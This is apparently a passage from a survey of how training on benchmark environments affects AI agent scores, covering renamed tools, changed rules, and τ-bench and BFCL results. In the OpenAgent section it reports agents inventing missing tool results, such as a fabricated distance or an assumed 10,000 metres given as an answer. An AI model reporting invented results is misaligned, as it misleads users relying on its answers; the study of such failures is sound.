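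The choice of practice data can distort the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative, which needs no separate training set, uses reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model is rewarded when its answer matches the most common answer among its attempts.

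With this preparation, an average gap of 27 points between fine-tuned mathematics models and their base model almost vanished. The original scores came from the models' own papers, so differences in test set-up may account for some of that gap. Models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, which suggests they had gained more than familiarity.

### Where equal preparation falls short for agents

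The GDPevo results show that unequal preparation matters for agents too. GLM-5.2 scored about 60% with notes from the training tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.63% without notes and about 67% with notes of its own. A firm that planned to prepare whichever model it chose would rank the two in the wrong order if it compared GLM with notes to Opus without them.

Extending the remedy to tool use is difficult, however. None of the 24 benchmarks used by Zhang and colleagues tests agents, and they considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. The original τ-bench has far fewer tasks. A developer could generate more, but would have to choose a generator, and Wang and Heckel's results suggest that this choice could affect the scores. Their method would also need changes. The most common answer to a mathematics problem is easy to find, but two attempts to help a customer may differ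 in many calls and messages, and it isn't obvious when they should count as the same answer.

Agent training also costs more per example. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on texts of up to 600 tokens, while a successful attempt in the office environment of Mehta and colleagues typically takes 80,000 to 100,000. An organiser would have to pay to train every model on the leaderboard separately for each environment, and some commercial providers do not make it easy to fine-tune their models. Written notes, as in GDPevo, avoid that obstacle because they don't change the weights, but they can't undo differences in what the models have already learned.

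Even if training every agent equally were cheap, the scores would be useful for only some purposes. They would help a firm choose a model to train on its own tools. A developer who wants to know how an agent copes with tools it has never used would still need to test the agents in an environment that none of them has trained in.

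## What happens when names, rules or feedback change

Researchers have tested what a trained agent depends on by changing the names, rules and error messages in its training environment while keeping the underlying tasks the same.

### The same actions under new names

Gu and colleagues published a test of this kind, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), in February 2026. They applied it to 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. Both collections include versions of WebShop and ALFWorld.

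PIPE puts a small translation program between the agent and the environment. The program replaces the action names in everything the agent reads, and converts the agent's calls back to the original names before they run. One version uses synonyms, so in AgentGym's WebShop "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press". The other uses meaningless symbols such as "z1" and "z2". In both, the agent still gets a description of what each action does and the shop works as before, but calls with the old names fail.

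The results for AgentBench's WebShop are the most dramatic. An earlier team made the AgentLM models in the table by fine-tuning Llama 2 models on AgentBench trajectories, including 351 from WebShop. Agent-FLAN was trained on similar data, which its developers rearranged to make the model less dependent on one format. The OpenAI models had no such training.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
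|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

AgentLM-14B (called 13B elsewhere in the paper) had the highest score with the original names but lost almost all of it when the names changed. Its average loss was 57.4 points, which the paper reports as a negative number. No OpenAI model lost more than four points when synonyms replaced the names, but GPT-5-mini failed almost completely with symbols. The table omits the Llama 2 models before their agent training, which would be the most useful comparison.

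For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four models themselves and tested each one before and after. This lets us calculate the excess drop, which is the trained model's drop in score minus the untrained model's. The next table shows the excess drop for Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, in three environments. SciWorld is a text simulation of science experiments. The "renamed" columns average the synonym and symbol scores.

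| Environment | Untrained, original | Untrained, renamed | Trained, original | Trained, renamed | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 17.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 | 15.8 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 7.0 |

In WebShop, the model kept 69 of the 76 points it had gained from training, so most of what it learned there did not depend on the words "search" and "click". In SciWorld, it kept 10 of 26 points, and in ALFWorld, a gain of five points became a loss of more than twelve.

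Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what tools do when they have few tools and plenty of examples, and memorise tool names when they have many tools and little data. AgentGym's training set fits this, with 3,930 WebShop trajectories for two actions, compared with 2,420 for ALFWorld's 13 actions and 2,120 for SciWorld's 26. The AgentLM models had far fewer WebShop examples, which may be why they did so much worse on WebShop than Qwen3-8B.

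The amount of data per tool is at best part of the explanation. AgentBench's knowledge-graph environment has seven tools and only 324 trajectories, yet the AgentLM models lost just 5 to 9 points there. Losses also varied between models trained on the same data. In the database environment, synonyms cut AgentLM-70B's score from 42 to 2, while AgentLM-7B's rose from 24 to 32.

### Why an agent keeps using the old names

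In some failed attempts, agents kept using old command names after receiving the new ones in error messages. In one WebShop task, a trained agent looking for a men's dress shirt tried to click on a filter. The environment rejected "click" and gave "press" as the correct command, but the agent then tried to click on a size. In ALFWorld, an agent kept writing "go to" after an error message had given "navigate to" as the correct command.

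Gu and colleagues counted these calls. In SciWorld, the trained Gemma3-4B used an old name 13 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 14 times when they were symbols. Before training, it used an old name less than once every five tasks. An agent has a limited number of steps for each task, so a dozen rejected calls can use up many of the steps it needs to succeed.

SFT can produce this habit because it rewards the exact words in the recorded trajectories. If every WebShop trajectory uses "click" to choose a product, the agent can predict the next word from the product page alone. It doesn't need the description of "click", because that description never changes. The agent may still have learned something about shopping, such as checking the price before buying, but it has learned to express each step in only one set of words and fails when the environment stops accepting them.

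*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) offers the same explanation for two games. It proposes that training on a single, unchanging prompt teaches the model to keep using its old action names or card values whatever the instructions say. To test this, the researchers built "fake" environments that give new instructions but still grade by the old rules. In one version of the puzzle game Sokoban, the prompt asks for moves as numbers, but the game accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right", so a model can succeed only by ignoring the prompt. This test reverses the logic of PIPE, and it has the advantage that a model cannot score well simply by being more capable.

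Longer training does not consistently increase or reduce an agent's reliance on the names it trained with. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the training data and tested it after each one. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with new ones. Later, the score with new names recovered and the gap narrowed. The recovery was weaker in an environment of Linux commands, and in SciWorld a large gap lasted through all eight passes. A developer who chose the version that scored best with the original names could therefore end up with an agent that relies on those names more than other versions do.

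### Interface Reliance

A lower score after renaming could mean that an agent prefers the old names or that it struggles with the new ones. To separate these explanations, Gu and colleagues designed another test in which the prompt lists each action under both its original name and a synonym, and the agent can use either. They run every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out.

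They summarise the agent's choices in a measure called Interface Reliance:

$$IR = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of tasks, and $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ are the number of times the agent used old and new names in task $k$. The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A metric value of 1 means the agent had no overall preference, and a value of 3 means it used the old names roughly three times as often as the new ones in an average task.

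Suppose an agent attempts two tasks. In one it makes a single call, with a new name, so the ratio is (0+1)/(1+1) = 0.5. In the other it makes 20 calls, all with old names, so the ratio is (20+1)/(0+1) = 21. The ordinary average of these ratios is 10.75, nearly all of it from the longer task. Interface Reliance is their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2. Gu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so a few long tasks could dominate an ordinary average.

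In SciWorld, the four trained models scored between 2.65 and 7.69, and no untrained model scored above 1.08. The highest value was 15.5, for AgentLM-13B in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, where the changed names were the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that precede each part of a reply. This value depends heavily on the constant $\alpha$, rising to 29.8 with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and falling to 8.3 with $\alpha$ = 2. An agent would get close to all three values if it used the old labels 14 or 15 times per task and almost never used the new ones.

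On AgentBench's WebShop, the measure was 1.00 for AgentLM-13B and 0.93 for AgentLM-70B, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a weak preference between the names. This is puzzling because both models' scores collapsed when only the new names worked. An agent that used both sets of names equally well should have been able to continue the task.

One possible explanation is that AgentLM-13B made almost no recognisable calls of either kind, perhaps because the longer prompt with two names for everything confused it too much to act. If both counts are zero, the ratio is $\alpha/\alpha$, which is 1 whatever the constant, and the model's value did stay at 1.00 for all three constants. Equal use of both names would also produce 1.00, so the value alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The measure can detect a preference in this environment, since the untrained Qwen3-14B favoured the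 synonyms and scored 0.45. A value near 1 is therefore reassuring only if the agent also made a reasonable number of calls and completed its tasks.

### Rewording the commands of a household simulator

Even smaller changes can matter. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) reworded the commands in ALFWorld and changed the simulator to match. They tested three fine-tuned models of the same size, along with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Two of the fine-tuned models, Agent-FLAN and one they call AgentGym after the source of its data, had trained on ALFWorld trajectories. The third, their own AgentRefine, had trained on a wide range of invented environments but not on ALFWorld.

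Four of the study's five "perturbations" reword the commands. For the fifth, the researchers kept the original commands and retrained the models without data from the test environments. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld's 134 tasks that each model completed.

| Version | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original commands | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
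| "clean X with Y" becomes "clean X using Y" (also "heat" and "cool") | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 24.6 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 | 17.9 |
| No space between an item's name and number | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| **Mean of the four rewordings** | 38.2 | 37.5 | 50.4 | 20.9 |
| Retrained without data from the test environments | 1.5 | 5.9 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
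| **Mean of all five altered runs** | 30.9 | 31.2 | 49.3 | 21.2 |

Fu and colleagues report averages of 36.9 for Agent-FLAN, 36.3 for AgentGym and 48.5 for AgentRefine. These include the score with the original commands, so they understate the effect of the changes. The mean of the four rewordings is the best guide to how much the models depended on wording. By that measure, Agent-FLAN lost 29 points and AgentGym 24, and both fell behind AgentRefine, which they had beaten comfortably with the original commands.

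Agent-FLAN lost 46 points when "with" became "using" in three commands, far more than when "go to" became "move to". "With" and "using" mean almost the same thing here, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly better with "using".

The retraining run shows where Agent-FLAN's skill came from. Only 672 of the 34,440 examples in its training set, about 2%, came from ALFWorld. Retraining without them cut its success rate from 67.2% to 1.5%, so the other 98% of its agent training had given it almost no ability to do household tasks in this simulator. The scores for AgentRefine and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are unchanged in this row because they had no ALFWorld data to remove.

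Fu and colleagues credit AgentRefine's stability to training on trajectories in which an agent makes mistakes and corrects them, but their follow-up experiment casts doubt on this. A smaller version trained without any corrections was just as stable, completing 49.3% of tasks with the original commands and an average of 48.7% over the four rewordings. A simpler explanation may be that neither version was trained on ALFWorld's commands, so neither had learned to rely on the original wording.

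### Changing rules and feedback as well as names

Renaming a tool doesn't change what it does. In OpenAgent, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Lv and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They built a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool finds a place's name from its phone number and another finds its coordinates from its name, so an agent has to use both, in that order, to get from a phone number to coordinates. Other tools calculate distances or ticket prices.

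The researchers replaced real names and phone numbers with random ones so that a model could not answer from memory. They generated 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks about different places. Both sets used the same tools, so the ordinary test is a held-in evaluation. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with RL. The untrained model answered 29.3% of the test questions correctly, the SFT agent 82.3% and the RL agent 91.4%.

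The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept. If a change affected several tools separately, the figure is an average. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better after the change.

| Change | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random code replaces a tool's name | 76% | 79% | 94% |
| A familiar name now belongs to a tool that does something else | 71% | 61% | 75% |
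| A price tool uses a different discount | 100% | 88% | 101% |
| An error message names a replacement tool | 79% | 70% | 98% |
| An error message gives a corrected value | 101% | 70% | 92% |
| A tool returns nothing | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| The tools work in reverse order | 69% | 48% | 48% |
| The same kinds of task in a medical setting | 91% | 72% | 96% |
| Irrelevant chatter surrounds the request | 48% | 91% | 67% |

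The scores cover all 880 tasks, including those that do not need the altered tool, so the effect was larger on the tasks that do need it. To check that the results were not limited to simulated tools, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and trained both agents again. They found the same general patterns.

**Names and descriptions.** When a random code such as `Tool_a2fb` replaces a tool's name, an agent has to find the right tool from its description. The RL agent did this well. The SFT agent lost more accuracy, but its proportional loss was no larger than the untrained model's.

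The test with misleading names gives a clearer result. A familiar tool kept its name but had a new description with a different function, while a tool with a new name did the old job. The SFT agent lost a larger share of its performance than the untrained model and called the familiar tool at least three times as often as the RL agent. In one example, the distance tool always returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, according to its description, but the SFT agent still used it and gave the result as its answer.

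**Calculation rules.** During training, one tool returned adult ticket prices at half the original price, and another returned child ticket prices at a fifth. In the test, the tool descriptions changed one of these factors to 0.1, so an agent asked for the original price had to divide by the new factor. The RL agent's accuracy did not fall, but the SFT agent's fell to 68.9% when the adult discount changed. In one failure, the SFT agent stated that the factor was now 0.1, divided a price of 18.8 by it and answered 94 instead of 188. An answer of 94 is what dividing by 0.2, the child ticket factor from training, would give. Training can evidently interfere with an agent's use of a new rule in a calculation, even when the agent has read the rule correctly.

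**Feedback.** Some error messages told the agent what to do next. One said the tool was unavailable and named a replacement. Another said a parameter called "mode", which had been 2 throughout training, now had to be 3. The SFT agent often carried on as if its call had worked, and sometimes invented the missing result. The RL agent usually followed the instruction.

Lv and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the agents' training. The SFT agent saw only successful trajectories, in which it never had to change course after an error. The RL agent made its own calls, some of which failed, and earned a full reward only when it eventually reached the right answer. The corrected values did not hurt the untrained model, so the SFT agent had lost an ability it started with.

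The RL agent had weaknesses too. When the distance tool required a new mode, its accuracy fell to 68.5%. An earlier version, trained for 160 steps instead of 280, scored 78.5% on the same test, even though it was worse at the original tasks. The RL agent was also easier to distract than the SFT agent. When the researchers surrounded each request with polite but irrelevant remarks, the RL agent's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 61.0%, while the SFT agent's fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%.

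**Tool order.** Each agent lost more than half its accuracy when the tools worked in reverse. In training, an agent used a phone number to find a name, a name to find coordinates and coordinates to find a phone number. In the test, a name led to a phone number, a phone number to coordinates and coordinates to a name. The tools had new names and accurate descriptions, but both agents often behaved as if the old order still applied. The SFT result is unstable, though, because that agent answered 15.1% of these questions correctly after 600 training steps and 39.7% after 800.

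**Unsolvable tasks.** The researchers also created tasks that no agent could complete, by removing essential information from the request or disabling a tool that had no substitute. The correct response was to say that the task couldn't be completed. When a necessary tool failed, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the SFT agent 0.2%. The RL agent also refused too rarely, but for a different reason. In one example, the SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had returned it. The RL agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then assumed 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer.

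Every training task had a solution, so the SFT agent had no refusals to imitate and the RL agent could never earn the reward for a correct answer by refusing. An ordinary test in the same sandbox would not reveal this problem, because its tasks all have solutions too.

### Is the altered environment simply harder?

A drop in score when tools are renamed might have nothing to do with training, because names carry information and removing it can make a task harder for any agent. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with numbered codes and tested three agents on three sets of tasks. Performance fell slightly on one set and severely on the other two. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) renamed 15 tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` and left their descriptions unchanged. Accuracy fell from 100% to 80% for one version of Gemma 3 4B and from 73% to 47%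 for another, but stayed at 100% for Qwen 3 4B. None of these results depends on special training with the original tools.

Some of PIPE's altered prompts are also hard to read, because the translation program replaces a word wherever it occurs, including in ordinary sentences. In the crafting game TextCraft, the original prompt said that the agent could look up its inventory with the command "inventory". The symbol version has the agent look up "the game z2 by z2". An agent that had memorised nothing could still fail to understand this.

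Synonyms are a fairer test because they leave some meaning in the name. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite images, changes only the first word of each tool's name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. But a poor synonym can still mislead. *EO-Gym* also replaces "zoom" with "widen", which could suggest zooming out.

Testing an untrained model is the usual answer to this objection, but it works only if that model closely matches the trained one. Gu and colleagues' AgentGym experiments meet this condition because they test the same model before and after training. The comparison sometimes changes the conclusion. In WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4B lost 23 points after renaming, but the untrained version lost 14.5, so the trained model lost only 8.5 points more.

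The other controls are less exact. The AgentBench results compare fine-tuned Llama 2 models with OpenAI models that differ in many other ways, and GPT-5-mini's failure with symbols shows that this version of WebShop was very hard for at least one capable model. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3's base version and used a related general-purpose model as their control. One of their rewordings also seems to have been difficult in itself. A version of AgentRefine trained on only 4,000 examples, none from ALFWorld, fell from 36.6% to 13.4% when they removed the space before item numbers.

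Even with the right control, one model can lose more percentage points than another but a smaller share of its original accuracy. When OpenAgent replaced names with random codes, the SFT agent lost 17 percentage points and the untrained model only 7, but these losses were 21% of the SFT agent's original accuracy and 24% of the untrained model's. When a tool returned nothing, all three models lost about a third of their accuracy, which suggests that this change made the tasks harder for all of them.

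The objection is much weaker for other changes. The untrained model handled new discounts and corrected values well, while the SFT agent lost 12% and 30% of its accuracy, respectively. Making the tools work in reverse order made the tasks harder, but training made the effect worse. The untrained model lost 31% of its accuracy, and both trained agents lost 52%.

An agent's behavior after a change is better evidence than its score. An unfamiliar interface might cause all kinds of mistakes, but it does not explain why a trained agent would write "click" a dozen times when the prompt never mentions the word. The high Interface Reliance values in SciWorld also cannot be the result of forcing agents to use harder names, because the original names remain available when Interface Reliance is measured.

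However, comparing a trained model with its untrained version can miss habits that the untrained model may already have. In AgentGym's database environment, an agent has to label its code "sql", a convention that appears all over the internet. When Gu and colleagues changed the required label to "query", Gemma3-4B without any agent training still wrote "sql" about seven times per task.

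## Evidence from customer-service benchmarks

The renaming experiments changed one part of an environment at a time. Several research groups have used the τ-bench family to test a larger change. They trained models on conversations from the airline and retail domains, then tested them in those domains, in telecom and on BFCL.

### Airline and retail, the trained domains

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 90,000 conversations that Simia, their simulation pipeline, generated around τ-bench's tools. They tested the models on τ²-bench's versions of airline and retail, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 25.0% to 56.0% in airline and from 48.7% to 61.7% in retail. Its average of 58.9% beat GPT-4o's 54.2% and the 56.3% of Salesforce's xLAM-2-70B, a model more than twice its size, and nearly matched GPT-4.1's 59.1%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 49.3% after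 the same training, compared with the 32B model's 36.9% before fine-tuning.

The trained 32B model scored higher than GPT-4o, which had played the agent in Simia's seed data of 5,000 APIGen-MT conversations. It scored lower than o4-mini (63.2%) and GPT-5 (67.6%), the two models that wrote its training conversations.

Prabhakar and colleagues had found something similar on the original τ-bench. Their xLAM-2-70B averaged 56.2%, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 52.9% for GPT-4o.

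Two other groups have since tested Simia's data on Qwen3-8B. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* trained a new copy on 50,000 of the conversations, and Hu and colleagues tested the published Simia model. The table gives success rates before and after training, in percent.

| Test | Airline | Gain | Retail | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, τ²-bench | 16.0 → 46.7 | 30.7 | 31.6 → 51.9 | 20.3 |
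| *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, τ²-bench | 13.0 → 35.5 | 22.5 | 38.2 → 43.2 | 5.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, τ²-bench test split | 10.0 → 50.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 → 62.5 | 17.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, original τ-bench | 14.0 → 28.0 | 14.0 | 41.7 → 45.2 | 3.5 |

Training helped every time, and always more on airline tasks than on retail tasks, but the size of the gain varied widely. On the original τ-bench retail tasks, the Simia model solved 52 of 115 and the untrained model solved 48. This small gain is surprising because Simia's tool list and rules came from that version of the benchmark. Training in an environment evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain there.

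Some of the variation probably comes from the test set-up. *Rufus-Air* (2026) kept the tasks, tools and grading the same and changed only the model that played the customer. One agent's retail score moved from 57.0% to 80.7%, although the ranking of the four agents was more stable than their scores. The tasks have changed too. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. Comparing a trained model with its base model in the same study is therefore safer than comparing scores from different papers.

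### Telecom, a domain outside the training data

Simia's customer-service data contain no telecom conversations. When Hu and colleagues ran the official test split of τ²-bench, the Simia model solved 25 of 40 retail tasks and 10 of 20 airline tasks, compared with 18 and 2 for plain Qwen3-8B. In telecom, the Simia model solved 6 of 40 tasks, compared with 8 for plain Qwen3-8B.

Scores rose by an average of 28.75 points in the two trained domains and fell by 5 points in telecom. Using the average gain to predict the telecom change would have given an error of almost 34 points. The test was small, and the agents attempted each task only once. If the samples were independent, the 34-point gap would have a standard error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The telecom loss alone could easily be due to chance, and the data are also compatible with a telecom gain of about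 ten points.

It is less clear why the gain did not carry over. Besides having different tool names, telecom gives the customer 30 tools that the agent cannot call, whereas in airline and retail the agent makes every call itself. Barres and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 solved 34% of telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. But plain Qwen3-8B scored higher in telecom than in airline, so telecom is not the hardest domain for every model.

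Hu and colleagues describe how MUA-RL-8B, another agent trained in conversations with simulated users, tried to check a customer's phone by calling the phone's tools directly. All ten calls failed because only the customer could use those tools, and the attempt ended when it reached the error limit. The Simia model did not always struggle with this division of labour. In one task it got a customer to pay a bill, switch off airplane mode, reset the network settings and restart the phone.

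The same base model scored 95% on the telecom test after Hu and colleagues trained it on data that included other telecom tasks, so a model this size can do well in telecom. Practice in the domain clearly matters, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the benefit comes from familiarity with the tools rather than from knowledge of the repair steps or skill at guiding a customer.

### BFCL, a different benchmark

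*Unlocking Implicit Experience* leaves Simia out of its BFCL results, explaining that the scores were generally low, probably because Simia's data came only from τ-bench. Hu and colleagues report that the Simia model scored 43.1% overall on BFCL, compared with 67.3% for plain Qwen3-8B.

The losses were very uneven. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.5% on simple single calls, from 36% to 1% on basic multi-turn tasks, and from 94% to zero on parallel tasks, which need several calls in one reply. The model improved only at recognising when none of the available functions suited a real user's request, where its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 88.7%.

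The score of zero on parallel tasks may come from the format of the training data. Simia's prompt shows one call in each tool-calling turn and requires the simulating model to keep that format exactly. An agent trained on tens of thousands of such conversations could have learned never to write two calls in the same turn. That habit would not lower its score on τ²-bench.

The Simia model's multi-turn failures also seem to come partly from customer-service habits. In one BFCL task, a user supplied an access token and asked for a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The model asked for the user's first and last name and did not book the flight. When the user then asked for insurance, it called the authentication tool 21 times in a row. Asking for missing details is sensible in τ-bench, where the simulated customer will answer. BFCL's user messages follow a script, so the conversation moves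 on whether or not the agent has acted. Some of the lost points therefore reflect a mismatch between the benchmarks' conventions rather than a failure to understand tools, but the agent would encounter such mismatches outside benchmarks too.

Hu and colleagues' tests of Simia models built on Qwen3-8B also provide a rough control, because these models have the same base but were trained on conversations from other environments.

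| Simia training data | τ-bench | τ²-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Qwen3-8B) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 67.3 |
| Airline and retail | 36.6 | 42.5 | 43.1 |
| WebShop, web browsing and operating systems | 18.4 | 16.7 | 64.4 |
| Office software | 19.0 | 9.2 | 65.8 |

The airline and retail data improved the customer-service scores. The other two datasets lowered them, although Li and colleagues found that both raised scores on their own benchmarks. Fine-tuning on simulated conversations can therefore raise or lower a τ²-bench score, depending on the environment chosen.

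The BFCL column is harder to interpret. The airline and retail set was three times as large as the office set and six times as large as the web set, so the larger loss could come from longer training. Hu and colleagues also had to change how they handled the office model's reasoning text on BFCL. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the three datasets produced nearly equal BFCL scores, between 39.7% and 42.3%.

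A model trained on τ-bench conversations can still score well on BFCL. Prabhakar and colleagues reported 69.25% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for xLAM-2-8B, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. But xLAM-2 was also trained on data from outside τ-bench. When *Unlocking Implicit Experience* trained Qwen3-8B on the APIGen-MT conversations alone, its multi-turn score rose only from 18% to 21%. The base models and test settings differ, so comparing the two results does not measure the effect of the extra data, but the τ-bench conversations probably account for little of xLAM-2's success on BFCL.

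BFCL scores are no better a guide to customer-service performance. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, EnvFactory-8B, an agent trained in automatically built environments, scored 77.6% on BFCL but 26.7% on τ²-bench. The two benchmarks partly measure different skills, so even an agent that uses no shortcuts might improve on only one of them.

### Training data from inside and outside τ-bench

If τ²-bench scores rise because models practiced with τ-bench's own tools, training data from elsewhere should help much less. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* tests this with GEM, a pipeline that turns ordinary text into tool-use conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on several datasets and ran every τ²-bench task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The APIGen-MT and Simia datasets come from inside the τ-bench environment, while GEM and TOUCAN, a dataset built with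 real online tools, come from outside it. The BFCL columns give accuracy on the multi-turn tasks.

| Training data | Conversations | Airline, 8B | Retail, 8B | BFCL, 8B | Airline, 32B | Retail, 32B | BFCL, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.0 | 38.2 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 43.2 | 28.4 |
| APIGen-MT (inside) | 5,000 | 23.5 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 44.5 | 29.5 |
| Simia (inside) | 50,000 | 35.5 | 43.2 | – | 38.0 | 48.0 | – |
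| TOUCAN (outside) | 50,000 | 20.5 | 26.3 | 21.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 | 35.0 |
| GEM (outside) | 10,000 | 22.0 | 44.5 | 30.3 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 44.9 |

The strongest evidence for in-domain data comes from the Airline results at 8B, where Simia beat GEM by 13.5 points. Simia's dataset was five times as large as GEM's, but size cannot fully explain the lead. TOUCAN had as many conversations as Simia and scored 15 points lower. At 32B, Simia's lead over GEM shrank to 2.5 points, or five of 200 attempts.

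In retail, GEM did slightly better than both in-domain datasets at 8B and beat them by at least seven points at 32B. A model can therefore gain as much in τ²-bench's retail domain from outside data as from practice with that domain's tools. The model trained on outside data may have learned how to read an unfamiliar policy, while the one trained in-domain memorised the retail policy. The BFCL results favour that interpretation, since GEM raised the 32B model's score by 16.5 points and APIGen-MT raised it by about one.

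Variety alone may not explain GEM's success. TOUCAN also comes from outside τ-bench, yet training on it lowered the 8B model's retail score by 12 points. Its conversations average about six turns, compared with 46 for GEM's, so they may have given the model little practice with long requests.

The researchers describe GEM's data as strictly out-of-domain, but the prompt used to generate its conversations weakens this claim. The prompt includes sample rules for a retail agent, including that an order can be cancelled only while it is "pending" and that changing its items gives it a new status. τ-bench's shop has the same rules and a nearly identical status label, and its order numbers begin with #W, like a sample order number in the prompt. These examples were in the prompt for every conversation, and they describe the domain where GEM did best. The retail test was therefore not entirely out-of-domain,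 though a few sample rules may have had little effect.

There is a similar problem with BFCL. A second prompt makes the conversations more difficult by leaving out information, adding requests that no available function can fulfil, and inserting long stretches of irrelevant data. These changes correspond to three of BFCL's four multi-turn categories. Without this step, the 32B model scored 32.5% instead of 44.9%. The step also doubled the average number of tool calls, so the gain may have come from longer tasks rather than from the resemblance to BFCL.

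### Seen and unseen tasks

Hu and colleagues trained their Trajectory2Gym models on tasks from τ²-bench's official training split and tested them on its official test split. The two splits share no tasks, but the training covered all three domains, so the test was still held-in. The average score rose at every model size, from 23.3% to 37.5% for the smallest model and from 28.3% to 84.2% for the largest, which has 30 billion weights. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 85% in other evaluations.

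The largest model's score on τ²-bench's telecom tasks rose from 12.5% to 95%. The benchmark builds these tasks by combining a small set of faults, so an agent trained on the training split has probably already practised most of the repairs in the test. BFCL scores rose by 3.4 to 11.9 points, but the training data also included BFCL tasks. None of these gains measures performance in an environment the models weren't trained in.

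The airline domain of the original τ-bench has no separate training tasks. Hu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 50 airline tasks, with new conversations in the test. Readers may be tempted to compare these results, which come from tasks seen in training, with results on the 20 airline tasks in τ²-bench's test split.

| Model size | τ-bench airline, seen | Gain | τ²-bench airline, test split | Gain |
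|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4 → 28 | 24 | 20 → 20 | 0 |
| 4B | 18 → 38 | 20 | 15 → 50 | 35 |
| 8B | 14 → 44 | 30 | 10 → 50 | 40 |
| 14B | 18 → 50 | 32 | 20 → 75 | 55 |
| 30B | 34 → 64 | 30 | 15 → 70 | 55 |
| **Mean** | | 27.2 | | 37.0 |

Four of the five models gained less on the seen tasks than on the unseen ones. If they had gained mainly by memorising the answers to particular tasks, they should have gained more on the seen ones. But this is weak evidence against memorisation, partly because each τ²-bench airline task is worth five points and the models attempted it only once.

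The 20 test tasks may not be new either. Both versions of the airline domain have 50 tasks, and Barres and colleagues describe τ²-bench's airline and retail domains as "verified", so some of the test tasks could be corrected copies of τ-bench tasks that the models had trained on. The corrections also matter because nearly half of the original airline tasks have known faults, and a wrong answer key can hide an improvement.

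The retail results allow a rough adjustment for differences between the two benchmark versions, because Hu and colleagues kept training and test tasks separate in both. The average retail gain was 19.8 points on τ-bench and 38.5 on τ²-bench, a difference of 18.7 points. In airline, the average gain was only 9.8 points larger on τ²-bench. If the change of version had the same effect in both domains, training on the test tasks added about nine points to the τ-bench airline gain. That assumption may well be wrong, but the calculation shows how seen tasks could have inflated the airline gain without this being apparent from the table.

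### Differences in data, teachers and formats

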